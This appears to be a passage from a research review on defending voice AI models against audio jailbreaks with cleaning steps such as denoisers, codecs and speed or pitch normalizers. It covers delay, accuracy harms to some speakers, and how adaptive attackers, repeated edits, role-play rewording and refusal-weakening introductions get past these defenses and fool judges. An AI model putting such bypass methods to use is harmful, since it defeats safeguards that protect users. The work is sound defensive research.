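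A speed or pitch corrector might do worse than an enhancer here. In the dataset that Moure and colleagues used, clinicians rate features such as slow speech, a flat pitch, breathiness and tremor. A normalizer could easily treat several of these as edits. If someone speaks at 90 words a minute and the target is 150, the corrector speeds up the recording by two thirds, which shortens consonants that were already hard to recognize. This is a prediction based on how correctors work, as nobody seems to have tested one on such speech.

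Children would have a similar problem. A young child may speak at 300 Hz. A plain pitch shift to a target of 150 Hz lowers that voice by an octave and makes an 11-centimeter vocal tract sound like a 22-centimeter one, which is longer than a typical man's. If a gate skips ordinary adult voices, the remaining harm falls mainly on children and on adults with unusually high or low voices. The average word error rate over all users could stay low despite this harm.

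There is little evidence on how cleaning affects different accents. Chondhekar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Rai and colleagues, which found that denoising can introduce or amplify demographic biases in recognizers. Chondhekar and colleagues used only Indian English recordings, so they can't show whether MetricGAN+ harms recognition of one accent more than another. Their results do show that training a recognizer on an accent doesn't prevent the damage. Parrotlet-a, which was made for English in Indian healthcare, had the lowest error rates without enhancement, but enhancement more than doubled them in loud background noise.

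A fair test would compute the rise in word error rate and benign refusals separately for each group of speakers.

### How delay adds up

For a cleaning step that works on live audio,

$$\text{added delay} = \text{frame length} + \text{look-ahead} + \text{computing time}.$$

The frame length counts toward the delay because the software can't compute a window's spectrum until the window is full. Windows overlap, so the software finishes each sample only after processing the last window that contains it. Look-ahead is any later audio that the method uses to clean the current frame.

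Take a denoiser with a 32-millisecond window that moves 8 milliseconds at a time, the sizes that Nasretdinov and colleagues used. Suppose it needs no later audio and takes 3 milliseconds to compute each step. The added delay is

$$32 + 0 + 3 = 35\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

If the denoiser also looks four steps ahead, that adds another 32 milliseconds, for a total of 67. Computing each step has to take less than 8 milliseconds, or the denoiser falls further behind with each one. At 10 milliseconds a step, it loses 2 milliseconds on each of the 750 steps in a six-second request and finishes 1.5 seconds late.

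Cleaning runs while the user talks, so they notice only the delay that remains after their last word. Even without cleaning, the system has to wait to confirm that they have finished. OpenAI's Realtime API waits for 500 milliseconds of silence by default. An alternative setting uses the words to estimate whether the user has finished, and can wait up to 2, 4 or 8 seconds depending on how quickly the developer wants the model to respond. A 35-millisecond delay from cleaning is small compared with these waits.

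Not every enhancer can work this way. Nasretdinov and colleagues' enhancer runs a 50-million-parameter network ten times over a stretch of spectrogram, which is much harder to do live. Neither they nor Chondhekar and colleagues timed their enhancers on a live stream, so the 35-millisecond figure is only illustrative.

A neural codec's frame rate sets its minimum delay. Each of EnCodec's vectors covers about 13 milliseconds of sound, and the codec can't finish a vector before that sound has arrived. A codec that produced 12.5 vectors a second would have a delay of at least 80 milliseconds. Look-ahead and computing time add to this delay.

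The VoiceShield guard added 0.136 seconds in Feng and colleagues' tests. Ranjan and colleagues, who built it, report 0.09 to 0.12 seconds on mid-range graphics processors. The 0.136 seconds is a better estimate of the delay than the larger rise in mean total time, from 6.345 to 6.573 seconds, for requests that every model answered. That rise compares 23 requests without the guard to 14 with it, and the totals include the time the judge took to grade each answer, which no user would wait for.

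A designer can hide much of this delay by running the guard alongside the model. If VoiceShield and the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni started together, VoiceShield would finish before the model's first sound, which in theory comes at 0.235 seconds, even with a 35-millisecond denoiser in front of the guard. The guard would then add nothing to the user's wait, though the model would waste some work on requests that the guard blocks.

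### Waiting for enough speech

Correcting speed takes longer than removing noise, because speaking rate can't be estimated from a single frame. At four syllables a second, miscounting one syllable in a second of speech changes the estimate by 25%, as much as the biggest speed-up in Feng and colleagues' tests. Reducing that error to 10% takes 2.5 seconds of speech.

The corrector could hold back the first 2.5 seconds, estimate the rate and then process the backlog faster than real time. For a six-second request, it would catch up before the user finished, so the user wouldn't notice a delay. "Turn off the lights" takes about a second, too short for a good estimate, so the corrector has to use a poor one or leave the speech uncorrected. The corrector could also let the opening through uncorrected and start correcting later, but the model would then receive a voice that changes speed mid-sentence.

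Slowing speech down also makes it longer. Four seconds of fast speech, stretched by a factor of 1.5, becomes six. If the model reads from a buffer, it just has 50% more frames to encode. But if the connection carries audio only at normal playing speed, as a phone line does, the last word arrives two seconds late.

Stretching also lengthens pauses. A quick talker might pause for 350 milliseconds between phrases. Stretching the audio by 1.5 extends that pause to 525 milliseconds, which exceeds the default 500-millisecond cutoff for ending a turn, so the assistant starts answering in the middle of the request. A developer can avoid this by detecting the end of the turn on the original audio and correcting the speed afterwards.

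Re-speaking requires the longest wait. A recognizer may revise a word when it receives the next few, so a system that speaks each word immediately will sometimes speak the wrong one. OpenAI's live transcription has a delay setting with five levels, from "minimal" to "xhigh", and longer delays can improve accuracy. The synthesizer also needs the end of the phrase to get the intonation right, since a question and a statement can begin with the same words.

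Published timings suggest that cleaning a six-second request would take roughly 0.8 seconds, on top of the silence that marks the end of the turn. In the tests by Islam and colleagues, the base version of Whisper took 0.083 seconds for each second of noisy English, or about 0.5 seconds for the whole request. Feng and colleagues' synthesizer took 0.307 seconds for an average plain request. The two timings come from different hardware, and a recognizer that transcribes while the user talks would save most of the 0.5 seconds. A larger recognizer could take far longer. The largest Whisper took 0.44 seconds for each second of Bengali, or 2.6 seconds for a request of this length.

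Part of the wait can overlap with the 500 milliseconds of silence. The system could start transcribing and re-speaking as soon as the user goes quiet, and throw the result away if they start talking again.

### Noise reduction in commercial voice products

Several companies already offer a cleaning step, but they disagree about whether developers should use it. In OpenAI's Realtime API, developers who turn on noise reduction can now set its strength from 0 to 1, and it defaults to 1, the strongest setting. Microsoft's *How to use the Voice Live API* describes a similar service with "deep noise suppression" that favors whoever is closest to the microphone. The service can also remove the echo of the assistant's own voice, and by default it waits for 500 milliseconds of silence. Both companies offer noise reduction to improve understanding and turn-taking, but neither says how much delay it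 adds.

Google Cloud, by contrast, tells developers to turn off noise reduction before its speech recognizer, saying that it typically lowers accuracy. It also tells them not to use automatic gain control, a simple normalizer that evens out the volume. SoapBox Labs makes speech recognition for children, and its *Best Practices* says that the software needs no extra noise canceling and that developers should always avoid resampling. AssemblyAI's *Apply Noise Reduction to Audio for Streaming Speech-to-Text*, however, shows developers how to put Noisereduce, the spectral gating tool, in front of its live transcription.

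These companies may all be right about their own products. The medical recordings suggest that a recognizer trained on raw, noisy audio gains little from a filter. But a filter that comes with a service may suit the service's model if the company tuned them together.

Audio may also have been filtered before it reaches a defender's normalizer. Chondhekar and colleagues note that operating systems often suppress noise by default before an application receives the audio. LiveKit, which makes software for live voice applications, warns developers not to run one of its noise-cancellation models on audio that another has already processed, because the models were trained on raw recordings and the results may be unpredictable. Adding a denoiser for safety could therefore mean turning off one that a product already uses to improve understanding.

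LiveKit offers two kinds of filter. Background noise suppression removes other sounds but keeps everyone's speech, while voice isolation keeps only the main speaker. Voice isolation would be more effective against an attacker's crowd noise, but it would also delete one person's speech when two people are talking with the assistant.

Developers can check some of these effects themselves. OpenAI lets them retrieve the noise-reduced version of the user's audio. They could transcribe the same requests with the filter off and on, and compare the errors for each group of speakers before relying on the filter for anything else.

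## Attackers who know about the cleaning step

Most of the encouraging results for cleaning steps come from tests against attacks designed for systems without one. For example, EnCodec stopped the "Hey Qwen" noise at most bitrates, but the researchers had optimized that noise for a model that received uncompressed audio. An adaptive attacker knows about the normalizer and designs the input to work despite it.

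### Why old attacks flatter a defense

An attacker who faces an undefended model $M$ looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes $\mathcal{L}(M(x+\delta),y)$ small. If a normalizer $N$ processes the audio first, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(N(x+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

A perturbation computed for the undefended model will often fail once the input is cleaned. This shows that the perturbation was brittle, but others may still work, and they may be easy to find.

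*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the designers have fully specified the defense. If the designers later change the defense, they need a new attack to test it.

Researchers who work on optimized perturbations have had to relearn several times that a defense must be tested against attackers who know about it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warned in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon find the flaw in most proposed defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that they could get past thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried to test them against attacks tailored to the defense.

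Language model defenses have also failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defense, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones.

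Tests of a defense called MELON help separate two advantages of an adaptive attacker: searching against the real system and knowing how the defense works. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a different task, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same suspicious action. An automated search that tried many inputs against the defended system succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the search, and knowing how the defense worked added 19 percentage points.

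None of these 12 defenses cleans audio, so the percentages don't apply to normalizers. But they are a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate when the attacker had no chance to search for inputs that get past the normalizer.

### What a fair test requires

A test should state separately what the attacker knows about the model and about the defense. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, a paper on image compression as a defense, distinguish three levels of knowledge about the defense:

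- **Black box:** the attacker doesn't know that the defense exists.
- **Gray box:** the attacker can run the defense and observe the result, but can't calculate how a small change in the input would change its output.
- **White box:** the attacker has complete access to the defense and can do that calculation.

The SPIRIT experiments gave the attacker full access to the model but no knowledge of the denoiser. A caller who edits recordings by trial and error submits every recording through the product's normalizer, so they can learn which edits work without knowing what it does.

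The attack should also target the whole system, including any guard and the normalizer itself. In one of their attacks, Räber and colleagues tried only to make the compressor distort its input as much as possible. A pitch corrector could fail in a similar way. Lowering a voice made SALMONN-13B more likely to answer harmful requests, so a test of a corrector on that model should include natural voices that the corrector is likely to lower by mistake.

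When a test uses several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the most damaging attack for each input and then averaging. Suppose one attack breaks requests 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks requests 41 to 80. Averaging each attack separately gives 40% for both, but an attacker with both could break 80 of the 100.

The test also needs a stated attack budget. For optimized perturbations, this is the number of optimization steps, which an attacker with a copy of the model can run in private. For edits, it is the number of recordings submitted to the product. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't make a defense look good by limiting the attacker's computing power. They don't consider a defense secure in any strong sense if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

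A weak result may also mean that the attack was poor. Prescott and colleagues found this with their first adaptive attack on neural codecs, which had made little progress toward its goal. One check is to keep running the attack until its success rate levels off. Another is to have people attack the defense. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the defenses and scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

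Finally, someone has to check that the answers make sense. Nasr and colleagues manually verified their successful attacks because automated judges are models that an attack can also fool. Judges can also miss harmful answers. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings of 100 answers and found that it caught only 65% of the unsafe ones. If such a judge labels 29% of answers unsafe and raises no false alarms, about 45% are actually unsafe.

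### Added noise in SpeechGuard

*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on audio jailbreaks, tested a cleaning step against an adaptive attack. The Amazon team built several voice models from the language models FLAN-T5 and Mistral and collected 360 recordings of people reading 180 harmful questions aloud. For each recording that a model answered safely, they used full access to that model to optimize a perturbation.

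They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was unsafe and relevant to the question, and used another model to filter out gibberish. This standard is stricter than SPIRIT's string matching.

The defense adds white noise to the recording before the model receives it. The table gives attack success rates in percent for attackers who didn't know about the noise. The noise levels measure how much quieter the noise was than the speech.

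| Model | No added noise | 60 dB quieter | 48 dB quieter | 30 dB quieter | 24 dB quieter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FLAN-T5, first trained to transcribe speech | 90.9 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Mistral | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Mistral, with extra safety training | 93.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Noise 60 decibels below the speech has a thousandth of its amplitude and is about as quiet as the perturbations, yet it stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks. The perturbations were evidently as easy to disrupt as those in SPIRIT.

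Peri and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defense, which added noise 24 decibels quieter than the speech. The target was the FLAN-T5 model that had first learned to transcribe speech. Within 50 steps, about 60% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 80% on the undefended model. By the 100-step limit, the rates were 68.2% and 90.9%.

With the same model and the same noise, attackers succeeded 2.5% of the time when they didn't know about the defense and 68.2% of the time when they did. Most of the risk therefore didn't show up in the test with unaware attackers.

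The noise still helped somewhat, lowering the informed attacker's success by about 23 points and forcing the attacker to make the perturbations much louder. They went from 60 decibels quieter than the speech to only 10, or from a thousandth of its amplitude to nearly a third. As with the informed attacker in the WaveGuard tests, the need for louder perturbations is a smaller obstacle for a jailbreaker, who usually has no listener to hide from.

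Peri and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more than 100 steps could do better. But the attack stopped at the first harmful answer, so if the system drew new noise at each step, some successes may have depended on a lucky draw and might not work again. The paper doesn't report how often successful attacks worked when repeated.

The defense also made the models less useful. With noise at 30 decibels, the share of helpful answers to 100 harmless questions fell from 81% to 69% on the most helpful model and from 42% to 30% on FLAN-T5, though Peri and colleagues call the effect minimal. Some of the drop may be chance, because noise about 30 times weaker seemed to reduce helpfulness nearly as much. Random noise alone can also weaken refusals. With three tries per request, it led SpeechGPT, an outside model, to give harmful answers to about one in five of the requests it had originally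 handled safely.

In a follow-up, Alexos and colleagues, some of whom had worked on SpeechGuard, avoided preprocessing because it can make a system less useful. They instead trained models to refuse attacked recordings. With 50 attack steps, their larger model gave safe answers 71.2% of the time, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training. The attack's success leveled off by 100 steps for most of their models. A test that reaches this plateau is better evidence of robustness than one that stops while the attack is still improving, but this test covered only 66 synthetic requests and used the judge that missed a third of unsafe answers.

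### Attacks designed to survive compression

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* warned that an attacker who knew about the EnCodec codec could probably adapt to it, even though the paper's own EnCodec result raised hopes that compression might be a more durable defense. The warning was based on an attack that failed when the recording shifted slightly in time, but worked once the researchers allowed for such shifts while optimizing it.

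In May 2026, Roh and colleagues showed that attackers can adapt to codecs too. Perturbations designed for compressed channels succeeded 85.5% of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. A conventional perturbation, optimized against the same compression, never succeeded more than 26% of the time in their comparison.

A codec has to preserve the parts of the signal that make speech intelligible, so a perturbation concentrated in those parts can survive compression. Removing more of the signal helps. In the banking test on Qwen2.5-Omni, attack success fell from 82% without compression to 36% at the lowest Opus bitrate, though speech quality also suffers at that bitrate.

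Roh and colleagues measured whether the model produced an output the attacker chose, such as approval of a bank transfer or a favorable verdict on a job applicant, not whether it refused harmful requests. Their attacker needed full access to the model, and perturbations made for one model didn't work on the other two. On spoken banking requests, AAC compression was much more effective than Opus. It held attack success to 2% or less on two of the three models, but the attack still succeeded 54% to 66% of the time on the third.

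### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who edits recordings doesn't need access to the model, only enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds 18% of the time. If a normalizer halves $p$ to 0.5%, that chance falls to 9.5%, but forty attempts raise it back to 18%. When $p$ is small, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts depends almost entirely on the product $np$, so an attacker can cancel a twofold reduction in $p$ by making twice as many attempts. A hundredfold reduction is much more useful, because the attacker would need about 2,000 attempts to get back to 18%.

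The assumption that attempts are independent often fails. In Feng and colleagues' tests, plain requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. If every attempt on every request independently had that chance, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed 77% of the time, but the measured figure for twenty signal edits was 22.3%.

One reason is that requests and models differ. Imagine 100 requests, of which 7 always succeed and 93 never do. The average success rate is 7% after one attempt and still 7% after twenty. If request $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the correct average over $m$ requests is

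$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^n\Big],$$

which is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average $p$. Attempts on the same request can also resemble each other, since a model that refuses a clip at 1.20 times normal speed will probably refuse it at 1.25. And some edits lower the chance of success, so $p$ for an edited clip may be below 7.1% to begin with.

Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern over many more attempts. After 7,200 edited recordings per request, the attack had succeeded on 59% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% with both Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o's Realtime API, and 87% with DiVA. If attempts were independent, a request with a 0.1% chance of success on each would almost certainly have succeeded within 7,200, so the 41% that Gemini 1.5 Pro never answered must have had a much lower chance per attempt.

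They also found that success rose predictably, roughly following

$$-\log(\text{attack success rate}) = a\,n^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the audio results at 7,200 with an average error of 2.5 percentage points. Someone testing a normalizer could fit this curve with and without it. If the normalizer changes only $a$, the attacker can make up the difference with a fixed multiple of the original attempts. A smaller $b$ would be better for the defender, because each additional attempt would then gain the attacker less.

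### Retries against an exact normalizer

An exact normalizer would turn all twenty edited copies into the same recording before they reached the model. A model that always picks its most likely answer would then respond the same way each time, so twenty attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one.

Re-speaking a transcript comes closest to this. Whisper's error rate suggests that it would reduce twenty copies to about six different recordings. If each recording has a $p = 1\%$ chance of succeeding, the attacker's overall chance falls from 18% to about 6%, although no single recording becomes safer.

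Many products choose their answers partly at random, and a normalizer doesn't change that, so resending the same recording can still succeed. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, reducing this randomness weakened the attack more for audio than for text or images. They suspect that the systems were already filtering incoming audio heavily, which would make the attacker's edits less effective and leave the attack more dependent on randomness in the answers. A good normalizer would probably have the same effect, so a designer might also reduce the randomness of answers to requests that seem risky.

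### The case for defenders

Attackers in published tests often have advantages that real callers lack. Perturbations that Peri and colleagues made for one model worked on another only about 10% of the time, even though the models had similar designs and training. An attacker who can't see a commercial product's internals may have to rely on this kind of transfer or on trial and error.

A defender can make attacks harder by choosing the cleaning step at random, for example by using one of several codecs or varying the strength of a denoiser. The attacker then has to find an input that survives most of the possible steps, which usually calls for a stronger perturbation. Attackers can do this, though. Roh and colleagues prepared their perturbations for a range of bitrates at once. They list randomized preprocessing as a promising defense against their attack but didn't test it.

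Random choice also gives the attacker a reason to retry. Suppose the system picks one of five cleaning steps at random for each request, and a recording gets past only one of them. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Picking the step once per account instead of once per request would prevent this, unless the attacker can easily open more accounts.

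Another option is to process the request several times and combine the answers, as Olivier and Raj did with transcripts. *SmoothGuard* (2025) applies a version of this to multimodal models by adding random noise to the input and clustering the answers. It reports experiments on images and leaves audio for later work. The system could also refuse a request if most runs end in refusal, so that a single run that happens to comply no longer helps the attacker. This requires running the full model several times per request.

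Query limits cap the number of attempts, $n$. With $p = 1\%$, an attacker who gets five attempts before the product locks the account succeeds 4.9% of the time, compared with 18% for twenty attempts. Time alone is a weak deterrent. Feng and colleagues needed about 58 seconds per request to prepare, submit and grade twenty edited versions, so 7,200 attempts would take nearly six hours.

A normalizer could make limits on repeated attempts easier to enforce. Twenty edited copies of a spoken sentence look like different audio files, but their cleaned versions should be nearly identical, so the system could recognize them as one request and either count the repeats or return its earlier refusal. This wouldn't stop an attacker who perfects a recording on their own copy of an open model and submits it once.

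The best evidence that a cleaning step can withstand informed attackers comes from research on images. JPEG compression looked like an effective defense until researchers bypassed it by substituting a version whose effects an attacker could calculate. Räber and colleagues tested newer compressors, some of which fill in lost detail realistically. For example, such a compressor may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and generate a plausible one.

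Realistic compressors were consistently harder to attack. With a compressor called CRDR, a classifier identified 16.3% of images correctly at low realism and 34.5% at high realism, under the most effective adaptive attack and the smallest perturbations tested. Räber and colleagues conclude that this robustness is real and doesn't come simply from making the attacker's calculations harder. But under perturbations four times as large, accuracy fell to 4.1% and 8.0%. The attacks also ran for only ten steps by default, so longer attacks might have lowered accuracy further.

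The closest counterpart in audio would be a neural codec or vocoder that replaces lost detail with natural-sounding speech. The generated detail could cover a perturbation in the same way, but an attacker who knows about the codec can still use whatever it preserves.

### Changing the words instead

An attacker who learns that a product cleans its audio can stop editing the sound and reword the request instead. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes preprocessing as typically giving partial protection against adaptive attackers and limited protection against attacks that don't depend on fragile noise. Rewording is one such attack, because a normalizer that keeps the user's words also keeps any story around the request.

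In Feng and colleagues' tests, an attacker would also have done better by changing the words instead of editing the signal. Role-play succeeded on 37.6% of requests with one attempt each, in about 12 seconds per request. Twenty signal edits took nearly five times as long and succeeded on 22.3%. Cleaning the audio would widen that gap.

Attackers can also combine repeated audio editing with a spoken introduction written to weaken refusals. When Hughes and colleagues put such an introduction before each request, repeated editing succeeded on 87% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of 59%. On the two Gemini models, the combination needed, on average, about 1/200 as many attempts to match the success rate of editing alone. A normalizer might undo the edits, but the model would still receive the introduction, and more clearly than before.
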